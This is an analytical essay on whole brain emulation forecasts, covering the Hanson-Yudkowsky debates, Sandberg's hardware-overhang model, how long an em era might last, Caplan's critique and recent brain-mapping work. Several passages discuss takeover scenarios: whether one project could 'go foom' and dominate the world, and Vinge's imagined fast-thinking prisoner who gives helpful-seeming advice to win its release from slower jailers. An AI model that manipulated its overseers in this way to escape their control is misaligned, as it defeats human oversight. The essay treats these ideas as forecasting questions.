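Unlike most inventions, emulation may be worth nothing until it works well. In a 2011 debate reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson compared it to a signal from aliens, which is noise until someone works out the code and then delivers technical secrets at a high rate. A brain model would likewise produce nonsense until it had the right rules for its cells, and then it would have all the skills of the person scanned. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that dialing 90 percent of his phone number correctly doesn't get you 90 percent of him.

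The threshold may be less sharp than that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes between the rules for how neurons respond moment to moment and the rules for how they change over hours and days. The moment-to-moment behaviour seems robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with only the moment-to-moment rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. If it also had slightly wrong rules for long-term change, it might resemble someone on a long course of a drug, coherent but with altered learning, mood and personality.

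An employer could probably get some work out of either. Most ems in Hanson's scenario work for only a few hours before they end or retire, so an emulation that stayed sane for an afternoon would be valuable. Emulations could still go abruptly from producing nonsense to being coherent for a few minutes, but turning them into dependable colleagues might then take years.

### Which technology comes last

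A breakthrough can change the economy quickly only if people can afford to run many copies of the result. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised an argument that he and Shulman had presented at a conference. If hardware is the last obstacle to machine intelligence, the first machine mind will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and they will need better computers to run more copies. If software is the last obstacle, computers will have kept getting cheaper while the software was being developed, leaving a "hardware overhang" that lets the makers run many copies, or very fast ones, straight away. Sandberg noted that brain emulation could also produce an overhang if neuroscience were the last obstacle.

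He later tried to estimate how likely each case is. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios, each in five steps:

1. Choose how much biological detail an emulation needs, usually something close to the electrical behaviour of cells. This sets the computing power for one emulation at human speed.
2. Choose a budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
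3. Extend past trends in computer prices, with an eventual levelling off, to find when the budget buys enough computing power.
4. Choose a year within the next three decades when serious scanning research begins. Add roughly ten years for scanning to succeed, and a much more uncertain delay for the neuroscience.
5. Date the first emulation to the year when the last of the three (hardware, scanning and neuroscience) is ready.

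In the model, emulation has an even chance of arriving before 2064, if it ever arrives. Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical computer prices, and the choice between them strongly affected which technology came last.

| Last to arrive | Main price data | Alternative price data | How emulation would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | 32% | Plenty of warning from emulated animals, then a few expensive human emulations |
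| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Perhaps many copies of very few people |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | Possibly no warning after years of apparent stagnation, then perhaps many copies at once |

Sandberg measured the overhang by how many human-speed emulations $1 million would buy when emulation first arrived. He thought emulations would start to compete with human workers when that number was about one. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number is between 0.001 and 1. In the other cases it is most often below 1,000, but about a quarter of the time it reaches several billion. He wasn't sure how seriously to take these extreme results, which arise when brains turn out to be simple and the breakthrough comes late.

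On the estimates for current chips, an emulation needs nearly $700 million of hardware, so $1 million buys about 0.0014 of one. If scanning and neuroscience were ready today, the start would therefore be slow. The longer they take, the more abrupt it becomes:

| Wait for scanning and neuroscience | Emulations per $1 million if hardware prices halve every two years | If they halve every four years |
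|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 20 years | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| 30 years | 47 | 0.26 |
| 40 years | 1,500 | 1.5 |

The slower column may be more realistic. Sandberg assumed that computers would have enough memory for an emulation many years before they had enough processing power, but memory is the main cost on current chips and has improved more slowly. He also left out the price of electricity, although in some scenarios a single emulation would use more than the whole world generated in 2010. Both choices make the model's starts too abrupt. On the other hand, the delay for neuroscience is a guess, as Sandberg says, and a longer delay would give an overhang more time to build up.

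In the 2011 debate, Hanson said he expected computing to still be expensive when everything else was ready. He was less worried about scanning coming last, because a large consortium could anticipate the final scan and pay for it together. He thought it would be more disruptive if the cell models came last, since nobody could predict when they would work.

People might react long before emulations were useful. James Miller, an economist who joined the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, imagined a group with $300 million that rents $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours and runs an emulation at a tenth of human speed. The emulation would be useless as a worker, but everyone could see that cheap ones would follow. Miller expected governments to spend trillions racing to develop them and to take risks with safety.

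Hanson's growth forecast also allows for some warning. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he says that a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution would take three years to go from the first unusual growth to an economy that doubles every year. The economy might then grow a million-fold in two more years, which would require 20 doublings, or one every five weeks. Factories much like today's could not reproduce themselves nearly that fast.

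### Could one project pull far ahead?

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing on Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world, or "go foom". In his post "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson asked the same question about ems and answered that the gains would spread widely.

He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than $1 billion. Most would run out of money within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures. He couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so rivals could quickly copy whatever worked, and the leader would be hardly more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to cut costs, satisfy regulators and win over customers, which might take months or years, and information would keep leaking during that time. Its owners could make trillions, and their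 country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but the leader wouldn't take over.

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* and the comments around it, Shulman replied that the leader wouldn't need customers for its ems. It could put them to work on improving emulation itself, on server farms supplied by a government. Without government backing, it could sell music, games and books online without revealing who had made them, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires. Selling ems would reveal their design, so the leader would do better to wait. Shulman thought it absurd to expect a government that understood all this to leave the project in private hands. A state could scan only loyal experts, test their copies exhaustively, and repeatedly restore them from saved states to keep their loyalties from drifting.

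Hanson called this a "basic economic confusion". Suppose an em engineer costs $25 an hour to run and clients would pay $200 an hour for its work. If the project uses the em for its own research, it gives up $200 an hour, as much as a rival pays for a human engineer. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money. Yudkowsky and Shulman answered that the leader would still get more research for its money, and that its advantage would grow.

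Hanson's accounting is correct, but it leaves out the shortage of experts. Perhaps only a few thousand people would know how to build an emulation, so a rival couldn't hire a million of them at any price. The leader could run as many emulated copies of its experts as its hardware would hold. Today's chips might hold only 2,000 worldwide, enough for a useful research team but not enough to dominate anyone. With a large hardware overhang, the number could be in the millions. Hanson's scenario is therefore more convincing if hardware is the last requirement to be met, and Shulman's is more convincing if neuroscience is.

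A one-year lead is also a bigger advantage at higher speeds. Engineers running at five times human speed could do five years of work in that time, which rivals might make up by copying the results. At 1,000 times human speed, they could do a thousand years of work, enough to redesign the product many times before anyone else had the first version.

Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted to use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing, far ahead of everyone else, but the team lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating the industry. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of users and builders. This is a fair warning about small teams, but a team with emulations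 might be able to make a million copies of its best engineer, which Engelbart couldn't do.

They also disagreed about politics. Hanson said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and that ems were a cheaper way to get work done and "nothing like nukes". He warned that people who expect a total war tend to get one. Shulman said he was arguing for treaties and inspections, because governments would feel threatened by a technology that made their citizens unemployable and upset the military balance. Miller agreed with Shulman that the incentives could favour war. Shulman's argument seems stronger, since it requires only that one powerful government see ems as a strategic asset.

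Yudkowsky placed emulations in "the modified-human family", not with AI. He thought a world full of them would be "more of the same but faster" and would fall short of Good's intelligence explosion, but he doubted it would stay that way. Hanson expected engineers to make emulations hundreds or thousands of times more efficient, and Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could do this without driving the emulations insane would also know how to make them smarter. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably contain a lot of unnecessary detail. Event-driven simulation supports Hanson's point, because it might cut the work 10- to 50-fold without anyone understanding what the neurons are computing. Yudkowsky's objection would apply to later savings, after engineers had removed the obvious waste.

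By 2011 Hanson had moved some way towards Yudkowsky's position. In a debate with Yudkowsky that June, he said that an emulation breakthrough at a time of cheap computing was a concrete scenario that "fits much more of" Yudkowsky's concerns. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

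### How long the emulation period would last

In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that the em era might end within a year or two and that he doesn't know what would follow. He gets this short estimate by measuring progress in doublings of the economy instead of years.

Hanson estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI that isn't based on emulation would need two to four centuries to match people in a typical area of the field. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries is 20 doublings. If emulated minds (ems) arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. Hanson assumes that AI research speeds up only as much as innovation in general, so an economy that doubles monthly would complete the remaining progress in ten months. He also thinks half of the em economy's growth might come from making more ems rather than from new ideas, in which case the same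 progress would take 20 doublings, or 20 months.

The faster the ems run, the longer this would seem to them. The last column uses annual doubling, which fits better with what factories can do.

| Speed-up factor | Subjective length of ten monthly doublings | Subjective length of ten annual doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 83 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 833 years | 10,000 years |

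Without ems, the ten doublings would take 150 years, so monthly doubling shortens the timeline 180-fold and annual doubling shortens it 15-fold. These ratios don't depend on how fast the ems run. With monthly doubling, the ten doublings would take ten months of calendar time, but ems running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as 833 years, much longer than the 150 years humans would have waited without ems.

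The estimate's weakest assumption is that AI keeps pace with the rest of the economy. AI has since improved far faster than the economy has grown, and ems could widen that gap by choosing to work on AI.

### A million copied researchers

In 2008, Shulman asked Hanson whether he would really be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month if he could first study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies that each ran at a thousand times human speed. Together, the copies would do 83 million years of research in that month.

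Another critic worked backwards from Hanson's own figures. If fewer than 10,000 people were working on AI and needed at most four centuries, no more than four million researcher-years of work remained. Hanson had several answers:

- A million ems at 1,000 times human speed would cost as much to run as a billion at human speed, so the em economy would have to grow a great deal before it could spare them.
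- Adding researchers brings diminishing returns. In some fields, progress seems to rise only with the square root of their number.
- Most useful innovation comes from outside formal research.
- Star researchers owe part of their record to luck, so their copies wouldn't all do equally well.

The table applies some of these objections to a million ems working on the critic's four million researcher-years. The second column counts every year of research in full. The third uses the square-root rule for the number of researchers, so that 100 times as many people make progress ten times as fast. The last also assumes that researchers working at human speed would spend a tenth of their time waiting for experiments.

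| Speed-up factor | Full returns | Square-root returns | Square-root returns and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 40 years | 40 years |
| 5 | 10 months | 8 years | 11 years |
| 100 | 15 days | 5 months | 4.4 years |
| 1,000 | 35 hours | 15 days | 4.0 years |

Diminishing returns alone would not make the era of fast ems long, because at Hanson's typical speed the work would still take only two weeks. Waiting for experiments would lengthen it much more. If the four-century estimate was too pessimistic, as now seems likely, all these times shrink in proportion.

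A hardware shortage could also hold the ems back. At 20,000 H100-equivalents each, a million ems would need about 500 times the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026. Reaching that level would take nine years if the stock doubled every year, or nine months if it doubled every month, which is close to the end of Hanson's ten-month era. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, unless a hardware overhang makes a million ems affordable from the start. Hanson accepted that AI would come soon after ems if "soon" meant a year or two of clock time. His main point was how much could happen to the ems before then.

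Newer work on AI researchers also combines steep diminishing returns with rapid progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that fitting more than a century of technological progress into a decade would take about 1,000 times as much research effort. This implies that progress rises roughly with the cube root of effort, which is less favourable than Hanson's square root. Allowing for experiments and equipment raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. The essay still expects very fast progress, because on current trends AI research effort would grow at least ten billion-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Emulations could not multiply nearly as fast if each one filled thousands of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that research keeps getting harder, but calls it a strong assumption that even hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would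 have a negligible effect.

The critics think emulation would speed up AI research in particular, so superhuman AI could arrive while most people still had their old jobs and the em economy had hardly begun.

Ems might also help by showing how a mind works. Hanson expected this to speed up AI progress less than twofold, because reading a brain would be like reading another programmer's tangled, undocumented code. But researchers could also change one part of an em, run it from a saved state, and compare it with an unchanged copy, which nobody can do with a living person. Shulman expected such experiments to help people write an AI from scratch. Each experiment would occupy thousands of today's chips, though, and nobody knows how many experiments it would take.

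Useful knowledge about brains might also appear before the first complete emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would first learn to reproduce parts of what makes brains intelligent, and that AI developers would use those parts without needing to emulate a whole person. The essay makes a possible exception for research that only maps the brain's wiring, and describes ordinary neuroscience as fairly unlikely to produce anything so powerful soon. But if a serious emulation project did, superhuman AI could arrive before the first em.

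## Can the consequences be predicted at all?

Some of the consequences can probably be predicted, provided that cheap emulations arrive while human skills are still worth paying for. The claim that copying lowers wages needs few assumptions, while Hanson's claims about emulations' cities, religion and manners depend on so many that a single error can make them wrong. Forecasts of dates have been inaccurate. The world economy did not speed up around 2025, and AI has advanced far faster than Hanson expected.

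### The wall and the dawn

Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to notice how hard the future had become to predict. They had once set galactic empires millions of years in the future. Vinge wrote that by 1993 their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future", and even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to minds greater than ours. He argued that once such minds directed progress, the world would be as different from ours as ours is from that of other animals.

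Hanson began his 1994 essay by saying that most futures fade into "a fog of possibilities", because so many other changes may come first. He made an exception for uploads, which he called "more like a crack of dawn than a fog". Many histories could lead to the first upload, but all would end with human minds that people can copy. Those minds would keep their human motives, so economists could apply the theories they already use for people.

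In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and the debate continued for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list. Hanson argued that any creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels at least in outline. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He defended the weaker claim that progress under superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, though his intuition still favoured the stronger version. He had also begun to take seriously the possibility of a superhuman mind whose conscious part is hardly deeper than a person's and whose brilliance comes from something like extraordinarily good intuition.

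Vinge and Hanson barely disagreed about ems. In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Vinge (1998) wrote that uploads running at a faster clock rate "would not become much greater within themselves", although outsiders would see a kind of superhumanity. Vinge's wall, the point beyond which he thought prediction fails, therefore comes at the end of Hanson's em era, when something smarter than a human appears.

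Speed alone can still make some actions hard to predict. In the 1993 essay, Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over years of its own time, the prisoner could think of helpful advice that would happen to set it free, even if the jailers understood its motives perfectly. If the prisoner ran at 1,000 times human speed, a guard who spent an hour considering a request would give it about six weeks to plan the next one. Economists can predict what such prisoners want and roughly what they would pay for it, but not what methods they will find to get it.

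### The sealed brain

In the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compares his method to a historian's. Historians have documents and artefacts, but they also use much theory to fill in the gaps. Hanson does the same with fewer facts, so he assumes some.

On the website for *The Age of Em*, Hanson says he assumes that emulations are cheap to make, then applies one standard theory after another and adds each result to a single consistent scenario. Where theory doesn't determine a value, he picks the most likely one, or a simple one that makes the next step easier. For example, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

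The theories apply because Hanson assumes that people can copy an em's brain, change its speed and make a limited set of tweaks, but don't understand it well enough to reorganise it usefully or merge it with another. Findings about human brains therefore carry over to ems. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson cites research in which mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by 1 percent per minute of rest. At those rates, workers need about a tenth of the day for breaks, with no more than an hour or two between them. He concludes that many em tasks will last about an hour.

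That inference fails if someone finds a tweak that removes fatigue. The seal has to hold for the whole em era, which lasts a thousand subjective years or more at Hanson's typical speed. Ems could spend those years studying their own brains, with as many test copies as they could afford. Tom West, a commenter on Econlib, couldn't imagine anyone emulating a brain without learning vastly more about how each part works. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be cut out while the rest kept working. That is true today, but it is weak evidence about what a thousand years of experiments would find. The seal is much more believable for the first months of the era, or for ems that run at only a few times human speed.

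### Which claims survive a wrong assumption

One way to sort Hanson's claims is to change an assumption and see which still hold. His prediction that wages fall towards the cost of hardware, for example, holds whether ems run at five or 1,000 times human speed, whether the economy doubles every month or every two years, and whether employers copy docile or ambitious workers.

The prediction of dense em cities is far less robust, because it depends mainly on the 15-kilometre limit for easy conversation at 1,000 times human speed. At five times human speed the limit is 3,000 kilometres, so ems in Madrid could chat easily with ems in Warsaw. Hanson's main reason for expecting dense cities would then no longer apply, though ems might still cluster around cheap power or cooling.

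His claims about character depend on who gets copied. He expects ems to be married, religious, conscientious and early risers more often than people are now, because those traits correlate with productivity today. But a weak correlation across a whole population may not hold among the few hundred best workers in the world, the ones worth copying. Early rising looks especially doubtful, because an employer who can restart a saved mind at its best hour has no reason to care what time of day that is.

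| Claim | What it needs | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying lowers wages | Cheap hardware, free copying, a few willing people | An enforced worldwide limit on copies |
| Short-lived copies do most of the work | Jobs that split into brief tasks | Learning on the job that is worth more than the hardware saved |
| Ems live in a few dense cities | Typical speeds near 1,000 times human speed | Much slower ems |
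| Ems are religious and rise early | Today's correlations hold for a tiny elite | A different choice of people to copy |
| Ems swear in particular ways | All of the above, plus a theory of swearing | Almost anything |

An argument also becomes less certain with each added step. If it has *n* independent steps, each with probability *p* of being right, the chance that all are right is *p*^*n*.

| Steps | Each 95% likely | Each 90% likely | Each 80% likely |
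|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 1% |

These are the chances that the argument is sound, but its conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. Suppose a ten-step case for dense cities has a 35 percent chance of being right, and that if it fails there is still a 20 percent chance that ems crowd together for some other reason. The chance of dense cities is then 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2, or 48 percent. Steps that share an assumption also aren't independent, so large groups of Hanson's details may be right or wrong together.

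Hanson claims less certainty than the confident tone of his book suggests. Slate Star Codex quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent overall, allowing for the chance that they don't. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, those figures imply about a one-in-three chance that they hold.

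### Caplan's five pages

In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked Caplan how accurate his book was by the standard of simple academic theories, compared with what other social science professors would have written. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that such theories "are not enough to even get started". He argued that everything depends on which people get copied, and that no standard theory settles that. He thought employers would choose "robot-like" people and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90 percent of the book's details wrong. He put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts. In another Econlib post, he called talk of ems' love lives and religiosity "silly".

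Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan did so in *Hanson's Predictions*, answering quoted passages one by one, and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". Rescoring the test on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted 23 quotations and set four aside, mostly because he thought Caplan had misread them or couldn't judge them. Caplan had accepted seven of the remaining 19, which makes Hanson 63 percent wrong. Six of the 12 rejections came from the assumption that ems are robot-like, and without those six rejections Hanson puts the figure at 31 percent.

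The last figure is generous because it counts all six disputed claims as correct. Leaving them out gives six rejections in 13 claims, or 46 percent. Caplan accepted the other seven, but three of them only as "very vague, but ok". The remaining four concern growth, the spread of productive teams, and the incomes and property of humans. On the page about ems' sense of identity, he accepted one claim in five, which was one of the three he called vague.

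This test measures how far one sceptical economist agrees with the book. It can't measure accuracy, since there are no ems to check against. It shows that Hanson's economic claims are easier to accept than his cultural ones, and that a single disputed assumption accounts for half of the rejections. Hanson later reviewed the economic literature on slavery, which Caplan had recommended, and reported in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that he found no support there for ems so docile that they lack human personalities. But slave owners could not search the whole population for the most obedient good worker and then copy that person a million times, so this literature is weak evidence either way.

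### Strawberries as large as apples

Hanson defends long-range forecasting with examples. In passages that Slate Star Codex quotes, he cites a review of a thousand technology forecasts, which found that they did better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. He also cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book that a later assessment found 80 percent correct on computers and communications and 50 percent correct on other technology. His example of forecasting a whole century ahead is an article that the engineer John Watkins wrote in 1900.

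Alexander replies that most of these forecasters looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and predicted simple quantities, such as population. Only Watkins tried to describe a distant society. Alexander checked Watkins's 28 predictions and judged eight of them (29 percent) at least somewhat right, which is close to the accuracy Hanson hopes for. Watkins correctly predicted telephone calls across the world, but he also predicted strawberries as large as apples, the extinction of all insects, and an English alphabet without C, X and Q.

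The missing letters illustrate Alexander's main complaint about Hanson's method. Watkins assumed that people would drop whatever was inefficient. Hanson often reasons that fierce competition will push ems towards the best institutions, which tend to include prediction markets, an idea he has promoted for decades with mixed success. Today's firms already compete strongly but have been slow to adopt these markets, which suggests either that the markets are less useful than Hanson thinks or that competition works less reliably than he assumes.

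Alexander also suspects that the sealed brain makes the future too easy to imagine. *Star Wars* has human pilots in its starfighters because audiences want stories about people, and he thinks the same wish partly explains why Hanson's ems fall in love and take holidays. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that these habits survive because they are useful. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and workers who build good relationships often outperform those who focus only on the task. His example is Alexander himself, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long, careful essays, and whom employers in an em economy would want to copy much as he is.

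This is a good defence of assuming human-like ems at the start of the era, when nobody knows which parts of a mind are safe to change. Hanson limits it to that period. He also claims more expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change than on how likely that is.

### Past trends or mechanisms

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what counts as evidence for an event without close precedents. In the opening posts of their debate volume, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. Looking for past cases, he counts at most three bursts of mutual improvement that changed the world's growth rate much. The work of Engelbart's team, the nearest thing to a real UberTool, was not one of them. He adds that farming and industry spread their gains far more evenly than the first living things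 did, which he attributes mainly to information leaking between rivals.

Yudkowsky proposed that such a burst is driven by "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term, and that he saw no reason why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams with tools do.

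With so few precedents, the forecast depends almost entirely on which ones the forecaster considers similar to the new case. An em project would need many small improvements, as Engelbart's did, but it could also multiply its own engineers, which makes it resemble the rise of human brains. A trend doesn't show which resemblance matters, so forecasters have to examine the underlying mechanism.

A proposed mechanism is misleading if it leaves out something important. Yudkowsky's argument for infinite computing power in four years left out the factories. Hanson supports monthly doubling partly with a mechanism that Caplan quotes on Econlib. One 3D printer can make about half of its own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, it could copy itself in five weeks. But a printer also needs plastic, metal, electricity and a building. Binder counted the whole supply chain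 and found that the fastest doubling with present technology would take most of a year.

Vinge argued that evolution tests designs by building them, whereas people test ideas much faster in their heads, and machines would be faster still. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took this to mean that progress speeds up with processor speed, and gave two counterexamples from history. Growth rose enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and it rose little over the past century while computers became vastly faster.

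The first example shows that speed isn't the only thing that matters. The second is weaker than it looks, because computers were doing only a small part of the world's thinking. By Amdahl's law, making them faster could not raise the total amount of thinking much. Past growth would therefore look the same whether or not growth would surge once machines did the rest.

### How the dated forecasts turned out

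Vinge's essay quotes Good's 1965 forecast that, more likely than not, someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

| Forecast | Made in | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | 1965 | Missed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | Four years left |
| Hanson: a jump to doubling in one month to four years, within about 50 years | 1998 | Open until about 2048 |
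| Hanson: a jump to doubling in one to two years, around 2025 | 2001 | No jump |
| Hanson: human-level AI after two to four centuries | 2016 | AI far ahead of this pace |

Vinge said only that he would be "surprised" by a date outside his range. He did better in his 1998 replies, where he suggested watching how programmers designed software. If they continued to design it deterministically, he expected the complexity to become unmanageable and progress to stall. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought superhuman intelligence was probably on its way, and that within 10 or 15 years the most powerful systems might be best described by comparing them to animals. Trained neural networks fit that description fairly well, and they began to dominate AI research in the early 2010s. However, in the same month as his replies, Vinge ranked a very sudden takeoff from finely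 distributed computing as the most likely future. The most capable AI has instead been developed over years in large data centres.

Hanson gave the forecast for 2025 in the paper that contains his growth model, to show that an 18-month doubling time was not absurd. His projection of past growth modes gave a "median prediction" of a shift around 2025 to doubling every one to two years, or growth of 41 to 100 percent a year, with "large uncertainties". In 2025, world output was still growing by about 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years.

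A median leaves half the probability for later dates, so passing the median date without a jump doesn't refute the projection. Suppose that in 2001 someone gave equal odds to Hanson's projection and to a rival theory with no jump for centuries. The chance of seeing no jump by now was about 50 percent under the projection and nearly 100 percent under the rival. The odds are now one to two, so confidence in the projection should fall from a half to a third. The lack of a jump isn't evidence against the growth model in the same paper, because that model's 18 months begin only when machines can replace workers.

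Hanson added that price trends would also make computers as powerful as the brain cheap by roughly 2025, so people who thought hardware was the main obstacle to machine intelligence favoured that date. Hardware has nearly kept to that schedule, though world economic growth has not sped up so far. On Carlsmith's central estimate, chips that match the brain's computing power now cost roughly half a million dollars, and AI made its great advances as hardware of this power became common.

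Hanson used a different method to forecast AI, asking experienced researchers how much of the distance to human ability their field had covered in the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent, which gives 200 to 400 years for the whole distance. He doubted that more funding would help much, citing a study of agricultural research. Alexander objected in 2016 that the study looked only at government spending on crops. He also pointed out that Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in under 50 years, yet had consulted no neuroscientists before allowing about a century for emulation.

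At the pace Hanson's experts described, the decade since the book appeared should have covered 2.5 to 5 percent of the distance. AI has clearly advanced further than that, despite remaining gaps. In November 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They did less well when Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

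The researchers Hanson asked were probably judging how far the methods of their day had come. Their answers could not account for one general method, training large networks with a lot of data and computing power, that would improve many fields at once. Estimates of how far neuroscience has to go before emulation could be too high or too low for the same reason.

None of this bears on what copying would do to wages, but it does undermine Hanson's reason for expecting the em era to last. He expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrived, so employers would badly want em labour for a substantial period.

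## What happens to the argument if AI arrives before emulation?

Most of Hanson's economics still works with AI systems in place of ems, but most of his account of em society does not. People can copy an AI system more cheaply than an em, and the cost of employing it depends on hardware in much the same way, but it has no human past from which to predict its motives. AI looks almost certain to arrive first. AI systems already finish days of skilled work on their own, while the most advanced emulation projects are still trying to make a simulated fruit fly walk by the same mechanisms as a real one.

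### How far brain mapping has come

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They have made the most progress on connectomes, which are maps of every neuron in a brain and its connections. The first, of a tiny worm in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, made with the Janelia research campus and others. The map covers the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many.

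Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammalian brains. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, and people have fully proofread around 2 percent of them, correcting places where software joined two neurons or cut one in half. Proofreading a single neuron from the mouse cortex can take 40 hours. At recent prices, proofreading a whole mouse brain could cost $1 billion or more, although a new AI tool from Google reportedly makes the work 84 times faster.

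Recording living brains is harder still. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that this will never be possible in humans. Modellers would have to infer what most human neurons do from their shape and chemistry. There is some evidence that they can, since the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength.

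Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives rough costs and dates for each stage. Schons led the work on the 2025 report.

| Goal | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Emulating a fruit fly or larval zebrafish | about $100 million | within three to eight years |
| Mapping a mouse brain | $100 million to a few hundred million | about five years' work |
| Emulating a mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s |
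| Mapping a human brain | about $100 billion at current prices | |
| Emulating a human | tens of billions | late 2040s |

The last two rows are consistent only if prices fall, because otherwise the map alone would cost more than the whole emulation. Schons calls these budgets and dates optimistic and allows for costs ten times higher, with delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. The human emulation could therefore slip from the late 2040s to the 2090s. The Allen Institute also expects a fly or zebrafish emulation in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades, but its forecast is barely independent because one of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 report.

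### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with 91 percent "behavior accuracy", without saying what that figure measured. The announcement lists Hanson among the company's advisers.

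Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The team had joined an existing brain model of about 140,000 neurons to an existing simulated body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar or dust, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The activity spreads through the brain model along the mapped connections.
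3. The program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body.
4. Separate controllers turn those commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The controllers had learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team used only a few of a fly's more than 1,000 command neurons, and set by hand how strongly they affected turning or speed. The fly's vision was "decorative", with little influence on its behaviour. So the brain model helped determine when the fly turned, groomed or ate, but not how it moved its six legs.

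Within weeks, The Transmitter reported that a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton had connected a network based on a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained the combination until the worm's wiring could operate the fly. Worms have no legs, so the result shows that lifelike walking is poor evidence of a lifelike brain. This objection applies less to Eon's brain model, which nobody trained in this way. Its feeding and grooming responses come mostly from the wiring, so they are evidence that a wiring map alone can reproduce some simple reflexes.

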